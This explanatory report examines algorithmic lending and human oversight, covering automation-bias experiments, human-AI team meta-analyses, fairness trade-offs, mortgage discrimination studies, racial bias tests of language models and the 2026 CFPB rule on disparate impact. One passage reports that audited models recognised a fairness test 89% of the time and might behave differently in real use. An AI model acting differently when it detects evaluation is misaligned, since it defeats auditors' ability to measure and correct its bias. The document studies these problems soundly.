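Much of the dispute comes from comparing systems with different things. Wang and colleagues compare a system with its developers' claims, while Meehl compared a formula with the expert it might replace. A lending model that wrongly refuses 98 good applicants in 1,000 may fall far short of its developers' claims, but it is still an improvement if underwriters catching the same number of defaulters would wrongly refuse 150. The critics partly allow for this, since they accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would do other serious harm.

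All four also co-wrote the 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, which proposes treating a prediction as an intervention and testing what happens to people when an institution adopts it. The test should compare the prediction with what the institution would otherwise do, such as apply categories or leave the decision to its staff. Results so far are mixed, in ways that accuracy alone would not have predicted. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, data-guided advising raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils would drop out appeared to have little or no effect. New Jersey introduced risk scores for pretrial detention in 2017 and detention fell by 67%, but Liu and colleagues caution that wider reforms make it hard to attribute the fall to such tools.

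### Does a lender owe each applicant an individual judgement?

Better comparisons would not settle whether group statistics apply to individuals. In 1942, the psychologist Gordon Allport objected to the inference that a delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending because 80% of such delinquents reoffend. He wrote that the delinquent's future depends on the pattern of his own life. Ten years later, the statistician Austin Bradford Hill answered a similar objection in medicine. He argued that if every patient is unique, a doctor's experience with earlier patients is no guide either. Recht describes both positions and places Meehl between them, but closer to Hill.

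Hill's reply is effective against anyone who thinks underwriters avoid generalising, because an underwriter who distrusts irregular income is also relying on past borrowers, probably fewer than the model uses. The reply is less effective against an applicant who asks only for someone to hear her explanation and have the power to change the decision, since she can accept that the lender will generalise.

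At the earlier price of $300 a review, hearing all 114 flagged applicants would cost $34,200, or about $34 for each of the 1,000 who applied. If the reviewers approved no one who would default, the hearings would pay for themselves once they led to loans for six of the 98 good borrowers. If they led to only three, a lender that judges by average results would stop holding them, but someone who believes that the lender owes each applicant a hearing would keep them.

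## Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

A hearing with an underwriter protects an applicant only if the underwriter can tell when the model is wrong. Advocates of human review think people usually can, given a well-designed screen and enough time, while advocates of proven systems think people often can't and want safety to come from something other than human review. By the earlier arithmetic on referral, a $300 review is worth buying for most applicants if the reviewer removes half of the expected loss, but worth nothing if she repeats the software's answer.

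### Why watching is harder than doing

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. It can cause an omission error, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. A dispatcher might overlook a grey smudge on a camera image because the detector hasn't flagged it. It can also cause a commission error, in which someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, like the loan officer in the earlier example of over-reliance. Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) reviews research showing that experts make these errors too, and that training reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it.

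*Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), explains part of the difficulty. When a machine runs the process, the operator's job is to watch it and take over when it fails. But skills deteriorate when people don't use them, so the operator is out of practice when she needs them most. Watching is also hard, and Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens (quoted in acolyer, 2020). More than three decades later, Strauch (2017), a retired US accident investigator, concluded that the problems she raised remained unresolved.

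Suppose an underwriter reviews four files a day, and the software is wrong about one file in 100. She meets one mistake every five weeks on average, and nobody tells her which file it was in. A smoke analyst sees mistakes far more often. In the earlier example, only ten of the 1,738 daily alerts were real fires, so she gets constant practice at rejecting false alarms and very little at recognising a fire. She gets no practice with the fires the detector misses, because those images never reach her screen.

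Green adds that institutions often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which can be harder than making their own.

### Nurses and a misleading warning

In 2025, Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University published an experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant assessed ten historical intensive-care cases from a screen of vital signs, laboratory results and personal details. The researchers compared four conditions:

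- no AI;
- an AI prediction, shown as the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care;
- AI annotations that highlighted relevant data;
- the prediction and the annotations together.

Participants rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to ten, and did well if they gave high ratings to patients who had an emergency and low ratings to the others. The researchers' own account, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), reports that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025) gives rounder figures of 50% to 60% better and over 100% worse.

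These percentages express the change in concern as a share of the gap between the ratings that participants without AI gave to emergency and non-emergency patients. If those ratings were, hypothetically, 7 and 4, a result 100% worse would mean that an emergency patient got a 4, the same as a non-emergency patient.

The misleading predictions did the most damage on cases that participants handled easily on their own. The algorithm struggled with some of these cases, and participants got them wrong once they saw its prediction. Annotations that didn't support the wrong prediction made little difference. Rayo said the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

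An average would hide the harm done by misleading predictions. Suppose the software is right in 95 cases out of 100 and improves performance by 60% in those cases, but is badly misleading in the other five and worsens performance by 110%. The average is still a gain of 51.5%, and it stays positive until the software misleads people in about 35% of cases. A hospital that looked only at the average would consider the software a success, even if all five misleading predictions were about patients who were about to collapse.

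The researchers therefore propose Joint Activity Testing, in which people and AI work through a range of difficult cases together. The testers include cases where the AI performs well, moderately and badly, and report the results for each level separately. A fire agency could show analysts an obvious plume that the detector rates at 95%, a faint one that it rates at 50%, and a real fire in fog that it rates at 3%. The researchers concede that this takes expertise and is slower and more expensive than testing the software alone.

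Nearly all the participants were students, and no patient was at risk. Each participant saw only ten cases, so the worst results must come from just a few patients' records. Specialists in another trial were better at resisting bad advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations by pathologists. In 32 observations, accuracy fell after the pathologists used the AI, and only 12 of those met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong output. The pathologists were identifying something already on the slide, while the nurses were estimating what would happen next. If that explains the difference, smoke analysts should catch more mistakes than underwriters, though neither study tested this.

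### Are two heads better than the better one?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, the paper uses Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples.

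On the measures that the experimenters chose, people with AI did better on average than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The loss was concentrated in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options. In those tasks, the pairs scored 0.27 below the better partner working alone. In creation tasks, such as writing a text, they scored 0.19 above the better partner. Only 34 results concerned creation, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Approving a mortgage and responding to a smoke alert are both decision tasks.

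It mattered even more who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, the pair fell 0.54 short of the AI. One set of experiments used the same screen and the same AI accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

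Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, an underwriter who second-guesses an estimate of default risk will often make it worse, because formulas usually predict such outcomes at least as well as experts. But an analyst who checks a flagged image should improve on the detector, because she can recognise most of the dust and steam that the detector flags as smoke.

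The three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, in *AutoAnalysis* (2026).

| | Experiments from 2020 to 2023 | Generative AI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Pair compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The shortfall has therefore persisted with more capable software, although the −0.35 comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results because most experiments never measured the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. The new analysis also excludes simple predictive models, so it is more relevant to a lender whose staff use a language model to summarise tax returns, while the 2024 analysis is closer to underwriting software and smoke detectors.

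*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed patients better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. The trial did not show that doctors using AI diagnosed patients better than the AI alone.

### Bankers who knew the advice was biased

A reviewer also has to catch unfair recommendations, which may look sensible in any single case. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested whether reviewers do this, working at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

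The researchers first paid 528 members of the public to act as applicants. In the hiring half of the experiment, the applicants added up numbers for five minutes. In the lending half, each received a loan worth €4.30, which tripled in value, and chose how much to give back. The researchers then trained models on the results. A "generic" model used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans more weakly, while a "fair" model left out both attributes.

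The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. By random assignment, 460 decided alone, 474 saw the fair model's recommendations and 477 saw the generic model's. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had performed. The researchers told the people using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no measurable difference, because the professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. They favoured women when working without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair model, and favoured men with the generic model. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair model did not reduce nationality bias.

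The professionals often didn't follow the model's advice. Even when it rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and her co-authors call this tendency to reject a machine's advice algorithm aversion, and say they did not observe automation bias. But the model's weak influence was still enough to reverse the direction of the gender bias. A lender therefore can't treat frequent disagreement with its software as proof that underwriters are correcting its mistakes, because they may be rejecting good advice in some cases and adopting the software's bias in others.

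In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for guidance on when to override the AI. Kaya and Bogers (2026), who study recruitment, report that few other experiments have compared the fairness of people, AI and the two together. The experiment also used small loans in a game, so its results may not apply to mortgages.

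### Can a human reviewer make things worse?

Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm even when the reviewers themselves do not. He surveyed 41 policy documents on government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, some require that staff be free to override the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" oversight, in which staff understand the algorithm and weigh all the evidence themselves. He found little evidence that people can do what these policies require. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. US judges often depart from risk scores, but typically by detaining people whose scores favored release.

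Green argues that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it gives the public a false sense of security and makes a flawed algorithm easier to adopt. It also shifts blame from the algorithm to the people overseeing it. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man based on a facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, as did the police chief, who had said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

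Green wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that any planned oversight works, and to get public approval. He would leave a decision mainly to an algorithm if the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, and entirely to people if neither is true. He writes about government but thinks much of his argument applies to private firms. It would apply, for example, to a lender that relies on an underwriter to catch its software's errors without measuring how many she catches.

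The usual reply to doubts about human oversight is that organisations can design and measure it like any other safeguard. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, proposes testing whether human oversight prevents harm and not relying on it where it fails. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a framework for designing oversight, in which the first step is to write down the task, its risks and how much the AI does alone.

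Green accepts much of this and calls the possible improvement an open empirical question. However, he points out that better oversight cannot fix a system with an unjust purpose and may make that system harder to oppose. If a lender set a threshold that ignored the household's losses, an underwriter who caught every miscalculation would still be applying that threshold.

Automation bias is hard to measure. When an underwriter approves a file that the software recommended, nobody can see whether she agreed or merely deferred. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) says that people may also dispute what the unbiased outcome would have been, particularly when fairness is at issue, and concludes that expert testimony is the only workable way to prove automation bias for now.

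### What the remedies achieve, and what they cost

#### Deciding first

A reviewer who commits to an answer before seeing the AI's has something to compare it with. Green cites experiments in which this improved joint decisions. But reviewers who commit first can still be swayed by the AI's mistakes. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 46 physicians in dermatology, who answered 16 questions each, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but in the 48 cases where the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, doctors abandoned the correct answer 17 times.

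The paper's counts imply that the AI was right in 87.5% of the 736 cases, so the doctors would have scored higher by copying it every time. Every doctor decided before seeing the AI's answer, so the experiment can't show how many more correct answers they would have missed if they had seen it first.

If reviewers need an extra half hour to decide before seeing the machine's recommendation, a two-hour mortgage review that costs $300 would cost $75 more. This is harder to arrange in smoke detection, because the analyst already knows from the alert that the detector flagged the image. The agency would have to mix in images that the detector had not flagged. Adding one for every alert would double the earlier 14.5 hours of daily viewing to 29.

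#### Showing uncertainty and reasons

Showing people the AI's confidence levels or explanations costs little once the software can produce them, but the evidence that it helps is weak. Across the 2020–2023 experiments, neither had a significant effect on how well people and AI did together. In the generative AI experiments, people gained more from AI that explained its output, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those experiments could be responsible.

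Reasons can also make bad advice more persuasive. When the doctors in Chanda's study were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. Stating the software's confidence may still help people trust it as much as its accuracy warrants, but designers should test this on cases where the software is confidently wrong.

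#### Seeding known errors

An employer can plant cases with known answers among the real ones and count how many the reviewer catches. Airport security agencies do this by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of real luggage. None of the experiments above tested whether planting cases makes reviewers more alert, but the employer would at least have the missing measurement. If analysts recognised 90 of 100 planted fires, their true detection rate would probably lie between about 83% and 94%.

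Planting 20 old fire images a day would take ten minutes of viewing time across the whole camera network and would triple the number of fires that analysts see. The software would have to remove each test before anyone sent an engine. In lending, a planted error partly avoids the problem of selective labels because the lender knows what the error is, such as a foreclosure it removed from the software's data.

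#### Limiting the caseload

Tired or hurried reviewers are less likely to notice mistakes, though none of these experiments measured the effect of a lower workload limit. Reducing an underwriter's load from four files a day to three raises the cost of a review from $300 to $400. If the software would approve an applicant with an 8% risk of default, the expected loss is $4,800. The extra $100 is worth spending if the added time lets the underwriter prevent slightly more than an additional 2% of that loss. For smoke analysts, Bainbridge's half-hour limit suggests shorter turns at the screen as well as fewer alerts.

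#### Dividing the work

A lender can give the underwriter a part of the decision that the software does badly, instead of asking her to check the whole decision. For example, the software could estimate risk from the credit record while the underwriter checks that the record belongs to the applicant and that the applicant's employer still exists. Only three of the 106 earlier experiments assigned separate subtasks in advance, too few to show a clear gain. In the 2026 analysis, pairs that divided the work did better, both compared with people alone and compared with whichever of the person or the software did better alone, although this too is only an association.

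### A trial that could settle it

Most of these experiments were short, and complacency may take months to develop, so a trial for underwriters should last at least three months. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) is about how to design studies of people who use an algorithm repeatedly. In the underwriting trial, the lender would randomly assign underwriters to work without the software's recommendation, see it immediately, or see it only after recording their own decision. The lender would plant errors of varying severity in about 1% of files and run the software alone on the same files.

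Suppose underwriters catch 50% of planted errors when they see the recommendation at once, and the lender wants to detect a rise to 65%. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two catch rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

planted errors, which comes to about 170. One hundred underwriters reviewing four files a day would meet 240 in three months. That leaves some margin for the fact that one person's results tend to resemble each other, and at $300 a review, the planted files would cost $72,000 per group.

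The lender should also count how often underwriters overrule correct recommendations, and weigh both kinds of mistake by their cost, because an underwriter who rejected every application would catch every wrongful approval. A second set of files, from old loans that the lender approved, could show whether underwriters improve on the software's estimate of default risk, though only for the kind of applicant who got a loan.

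A fire agency could randomise by shift, because colleagues in one room influence each other. It would add recordings of real fires, dust and fog to the live queue, including fires that the detector rates very low, and measure how many the analysts recognise and how quickly. A trial during live work is feasible, since researchers in Copenhagen have randomised AI alerts to dispatchers taking real emergency calls.

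Referring cases to human reviewers is worth keeping in the design if they catch most of the serious errors without overturning many correct recommendations. If they do no better than the software alone, the lender or agency should stop counting them as a safeguard against the software's errors and spend the money on automatic checks, better data or appeals.

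## Whether a lending model can be both accurate and fair

A lender can turn away a much larger share of good borrowers in one racial group than in another, even if reviewers catch every miscalculation, the model never uses race, and its probabilities are correct for both groups. Researchers measure fairness in several ways, and a model that does well on one measure often has to do badly on another.

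### Two groups and one score

Suppose a score sorts applicants into a low-risk class, in which 2% default, and a high-risk class, in which 20% do. These rates hold in both group A and group B, so the score is calibrated for both. Group A has 900 low-risk and 100 high-risk applicants, while group B has 500 of each. The lender refuses everyone in the high-risk class.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
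| Share of all applicants who would default | 3.8% | 11% |
| Share of applicants refused | 10% | 50% |
| Share of refused applicants who would have defaulted | 20% | 20% |
| Share of good borrowers refused | 80 of 962, or 8.3% | 400 of 890, or 44.9% |
| Share of defaulters approved | 18 of 38, or 47% | 10 of 110, or 9% |

The lender can argue from the third row that it treats equal risks equally, but a good borrower in group B can object that, according to the fourth row, she is more than five times as likely to be refused a loan as a good borrower in group A.

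The lender could equalise the fourth row by approving about 407 of the 500 high-risk applicants in group B. At the costs used earlier, those loans would lose the lender an average of $7,200 each, or about $2.9 million in total. The lender would also refuse people in group A while lending to people in group B with the same 20% risk. It could instead refuse about 360 low-risk applicants in group A, which would equalise the rates without helping anyone.

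### Why the measures conflict

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this conflict is general. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, people who will repay have the same average score in both groups, and people who will default have the same average score in both groups. In the example, people who will repay have an average score of 3.5% in group A and 10.1% in group B, and people who will default have an average score of 11.5% in group A and 18.4% in group B.

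A few lines of algebra show why the conditions clash. Let *x* be the average score of people who will repay and *y* the average score of people who will default, and suppose that both are the same in each group. If *b* is the share of a group that defaults, calibration requires the group's average score to equal *b*:

(1 − *b*)*x* + *by* = *b*, so *x* / (1 − *y*) = *b* / (1 − *b*)

The left side of the second equation is the same for both groups, so *b* must be the same too. The only exception is a perfect score, with *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which satisfies the first equation whatever *b* is. Kleinberg and his co-authors also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The proof applies to scores from any source, so replacing the model with an underwriter does not avoid the problem.

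Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. In lending terms, let *w* be the share of good borrowers refused, *d* the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted, and *m* the share of defaulters approved. Then:

*w* = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − *d*) / *d*] × (1 − *m*)

If a high-risk rating means the same chance of default in two groups with different default rates, the groups cannot also match on both the share of repayers wrongly rated high-risk and the share of defaulters the model misses. "Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact" showed this kind of conflict in COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to get a high-risk rating as white defendants who did not. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating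 meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were correct, which was possible because 51% of black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants.

Neither paper recommends one measure over the others. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. The proofs assume that base rates are fixed, but a lender can raise one group's default rate by charging that group more interest.

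### What mortgage data show

#### Prices at online and traditional lenders

In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022), Bartlett, Morse and colleagues tested whether minority borrowers pay more for mortgages. A higher price for a riskier loan might be justified, so they looked at loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, which take on the credit risk and charge the lender a fee that depends mainly on the borrower's credit score and down payment. Differences in interest rates between borrowers in the same fee band should therefore have little to do with default risk.

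Black and Latino borrowers still paid more than others in the same band. The researchers estimated the extra cost at more than $450 million a year, including loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). On loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gap was about as large at online lenders as at traditional ones, but on FHA loans, online lenders had smaller gaps in most of the periods studied. An earlier version of the paper, from 2019, found that traditional lenders discriminated in approvals and online lenders did not.

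An algorithm can produce a racial price gap without any information about race. If it charges more to people who are unlikely to shop around, a group with fewer lenders nearby will pay more. But interest is only part of a mortgage's price. In *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (2021), Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo also counted the upfront payments that borrowers make in return for a lower rate. In their sample of federally insured loans, those payments offset the racial gaps in interest rates. The two studies disagree about whether minority borrowers pay more overall, but neither supports the idea that automation removes every difference.

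#### Who gains from a better model

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster et al., 2022) examines what happens when lenders adopt more flexible models. It compares the default risk that a traditional statistical model and machine learning each estimated for US mortgage borrowers. Machine learning predicted default better, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to see their estimated risk fall. In a simulated market, machine learning also widened the differences in interest rates, both between groups and within them.

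A flexible model might do this by inferring a borrower's race from other inputs. Fuster and his colleagues found that this explained little of the change. Most of the change came from the model's ability to fit more complicated relationships between the inputs and default, so removing inputs that reveal race would not undo it.

#### Noisy credit files

A score can also be less informative about one group than another. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit records of 50 million anonymised US consumers to data on their homes, mortgages and social background. They measured how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted later default. For refused applicants, whose outcomes were missing, they checked whether those people fell behind on other debts, such as car loans.

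The score's AUC was 7% to 9% lower for minority or low-income mortgage applicants. Neither training a separate model for each group nor giving disadvantaged groups more weight in training meaningfully reduced the gap, even with machine learning and hundreds of inputs. About half the gap came from the contents of the credit files, such as how many loans and years they covered. The problem can sustain itself because people who are refused loans don't build the records that would help them the next time they apply.

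Better information could help both the lender and group B's good borrowers. Suppose new data divided group B's 500 high-risk applicants into 300 with a 4% chance of default and 200 with a 44% chance. The lender would approve the 300 and earn about $1 million more. It would refuse 12.6% of group B's good borrowers instead of 44.9%, nearly closing the gap with group A.

Blattner and Nelson estimated the possible gain for the real market using the timing of bank examinations that reward lending in poorer areas. Banks approve more loans just before these examinations, and the extra borrowers show how risky applicants near the cut-off are. In the resulting model of the market, making scores equally precise for everyone reduced the gap in approval rates by up to half. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, and a long credit history takes years to build. Many people with short credit files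 do have a history of rent payments, which Desktop Underwriter can already consider.

### Language models as underwriters

Banks have also considered giving mortgage files to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Donald Bowen, McKay Price and colleagues ran the first widely noticed test in 2024 and reported it in a working paper now called *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*. They took real US applications, varied the stated race and the credit score, and asked the models whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. The models recommended more refusals and higher rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. A Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher than a white applicant for the same chance of approval. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the approval gap and reduced the gap in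 interest rates.

Developers have since replaced those models, and later tests have had mixed results. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) also told models each applicant's race. Given a short description of the loan, three models recommended interest rates that differed by race by at least 13.1 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), which is about $390 in the first year of a $300,000 loan. An earlier study had found a gap of 13.1 basis points in mortgage data before adjusting for differences between borrowers. The models' gaps were generally smaller when the file included more detail, such as the applicant's debts and income.

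Two tests from 2026 signalled race only through the applicant's name and found almost no differences by race in the final decisions. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The requests covered hiring, consumer credit and medical triage. The models rated some applicants from 1 to 5, approved or refused others, and ranked others in groups of four. Chance alone would make about two of the 36 planned comparisons between groups look significant at the usual 5% level. After correcting for this, the researchers found no significant difference.

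The evidence is weaker for lending than for hiring. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 credit profiles, all synthetic, and their ranking test could not rule out a penalty as large as the one earlier research had reported for charity applications. When the models compared identical files under different names and were later asked what the request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. A model that recognises a test might behave differently in real use. But when the researchers disguised the comparison by varying the quality of the files, the recognition rate fell to 2%, and they still found no significant gap. Being listed first helped a candidate at least as much as any demographic difference they measured.

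*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested three smaller models on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The two researchers work at the Bank of England but were not speaking for it. The applications in each pair were identical except that one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with white Americans. The models approved both groups at the same rate, but the models' internal numbers differed between the two applications in each pair, and the difference grew as the models processed the file.

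To check whether this hidden difference mattered, the researchers averaged it over all the pairs, multiplied it by up to 40 and added it to the model's internal numbers while it was processing other applications. At sensitive stages, this reversed nearly all the decisions. The result suggests that the models' fairness could be fragile, but it does not show that they discriminate, because no lender would make this change in normal use. The researchers also produced consistent bias by retraining fewer than 6,000 of one model's parameters, so a lender that adapts a model to its own loans should repeat the fairness tests afterwards.

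The clearest bias in the 2026 tests came at an earlier step, when the software read an applicant's documents. *MortarBench* (2026) inserted incoming transfers into bank statements and varied only the sender's name. Seven models classified transfers from people with English names as foreign 15.7% of the time. The rate for non-English names was on average 58.3 percentage points higher, and the developers' own software still left a gap of 33.1 points. A lender may demand extra paperwork for money from abroad, so some applicants could face delays that others with the same finances would not.

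A test that compares final decisions on tidy summaries would miss this. Lenders are also more likely to use these models for reading documents. Tripathy and Buckmann note that language models typically predict default less well than established methods when the data is already in a table, but can extract information from text that those methods cannot use.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

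The equally accurate models described by the Rashomon effect don't all reject the same applicants, so one of them may approve more members of a disadvantaged group at no cost to the lender.

To find it, a developer first chooses a measure of disparity. A common one is the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by another's. In the example above it is 50% / 90%, or 0.56. The developer then trains many candidates by removing inputs, changing settings, or adding a penalty to the quantity that the training process minimises:

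prediction error + λ × (gap between the groups' average scores)

A higher λ puts more weight on closing the gap. The developer discards the candidate models that lose too much accuracy and tests the best remaining ones on new applicants. The search uses applicants' race, but the finished model does not. Mortgage lenders usually have this data because federal law requires them to ask applicants about race, while most other lenders have to estimate it from names and addresses.

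Suppose the search finds a model that refuses 150 people in group A and 450 in group B, instead of 100 and 500. One in five of the refused applicants in each group would have defaulted, as before. The lender avoids the same 120 defaults and turns away the same 480 good borrowers, so its profit doesn't change. The adverse impact ratio rises to 0.65, and the share of good borrowers refused falls to 40.4% in group B but rises to 12.5% in group A. Forty more good borrowers in group B get loans and 40 fewer in group A do, so an equally accurate model can still leave some people worse off.

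FinRegLab and its Stanford partners found that automated searches on their credit card models reduced disparities with less loss of accuracy than the traditional method of removing suspect inputs. But a search can only choose among models that the data supports, so it cannot fill in the history missing from a thin credit file.

Some of the improvement may also be luck. With 1,000 test applicants from each group, chance alone typically moves the gap in approval rates by nearly two percentage points, and a developer who picks the best of several hundred candidate models will tend to pick one whose test results benefited from chance. Selective labels are another problem, because the new model approves people whom the old one refused, and nobody observed whether those people would have repaid.

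The hardest question is how much accuracy a lender must give up to reduce disparities. Upstart, the lending platform, agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model on behalf of civil rights groups. According to the firm's final report in 2024, it found an alternative model with smaller disparities, but the two sides could not agree on whether the alternative was accurate enough for Upstart to have to adopt it.

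### The legal dispute over disparate impact

US law gave lenders a reason to run these searches. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule burdens a protected group more than others, whatever the intent. From 1977, Regulation B recognised disparate impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender could defend a rule by showing a legitimate business need, but not if less discriminatory means could reasonably meet that need equally well.

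The CFPB ended this with a rule published on 22 April 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) gives the effective date as 21 July. Regulation B now states that the Act does not allow such claims. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, including the deliberate use of a neutral factor as a stand-in for race. Lenders must also still tell applicants why they were refused.

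#### What the Act's words mean

The CFPB bases its case on the text of the Act, which it says neither mentions disparate impact nor contains the "effects-based language" found in other laws, according to Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026). The original regulation relied instead on records of Congress's deliberations. The CFPB concluded that following the statute mattered more than protecting people who had relied on the old reading. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the agency adopted the rule as proposed despite about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

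Critics argue that the same text covers disparate impact. The Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The National Consumer Law Center, in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), argues that the Supreme Court in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) read equivalent words in employment law to cover disparate impact, and that Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it wrote the Act. Agencies under both parties accepted this view for decades, and Congress amended the Act several times without rejecting it.

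The comparison with *Griggs* is weakened because the employment law also prohibits practices that "adversely affect" a worker's status because of race, and the credit law has no such phrase. But the history that the critics cite is unusually direct, since committee reports from both houses of Congress endorsed the *Griggs* approach for credit. The Supreme Court has never decided the question. Since 2024, courts have had to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading, so neither the old regulation nor the new one settles the question.

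#### The court challenges

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued the CFPB in Washington on 27 May 2026. One of them, SolasAI, sells software that reduces bias in credit models, so it has a commercial interest in the old rule. The plaintiffs also object to how the CFPB made the rule, including the 32-day comment period and the analysis of costs and benefits. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026) reports that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. Perera's *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law* (2026) reports that in November the CFPB asked the judge to uphold the rule and described the challenge as largely a policy disagreement.

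The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit in federal court in Boston on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The rule remains in force while both cases continue.

#### Mortgages under housing and state law

The change matters less for mortgages than for car loans or credit cards, because the Fair Housing Act also covers home lending. In 2015, the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that the Act allows disparate impact claims. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate impact regulation, but an agency cannot overturn the Court's decision. The department can stop bringing cases, though, and an April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to move away from disparate impact. Enforcement therefore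 depends increasingly on private plaintiffs and the states.

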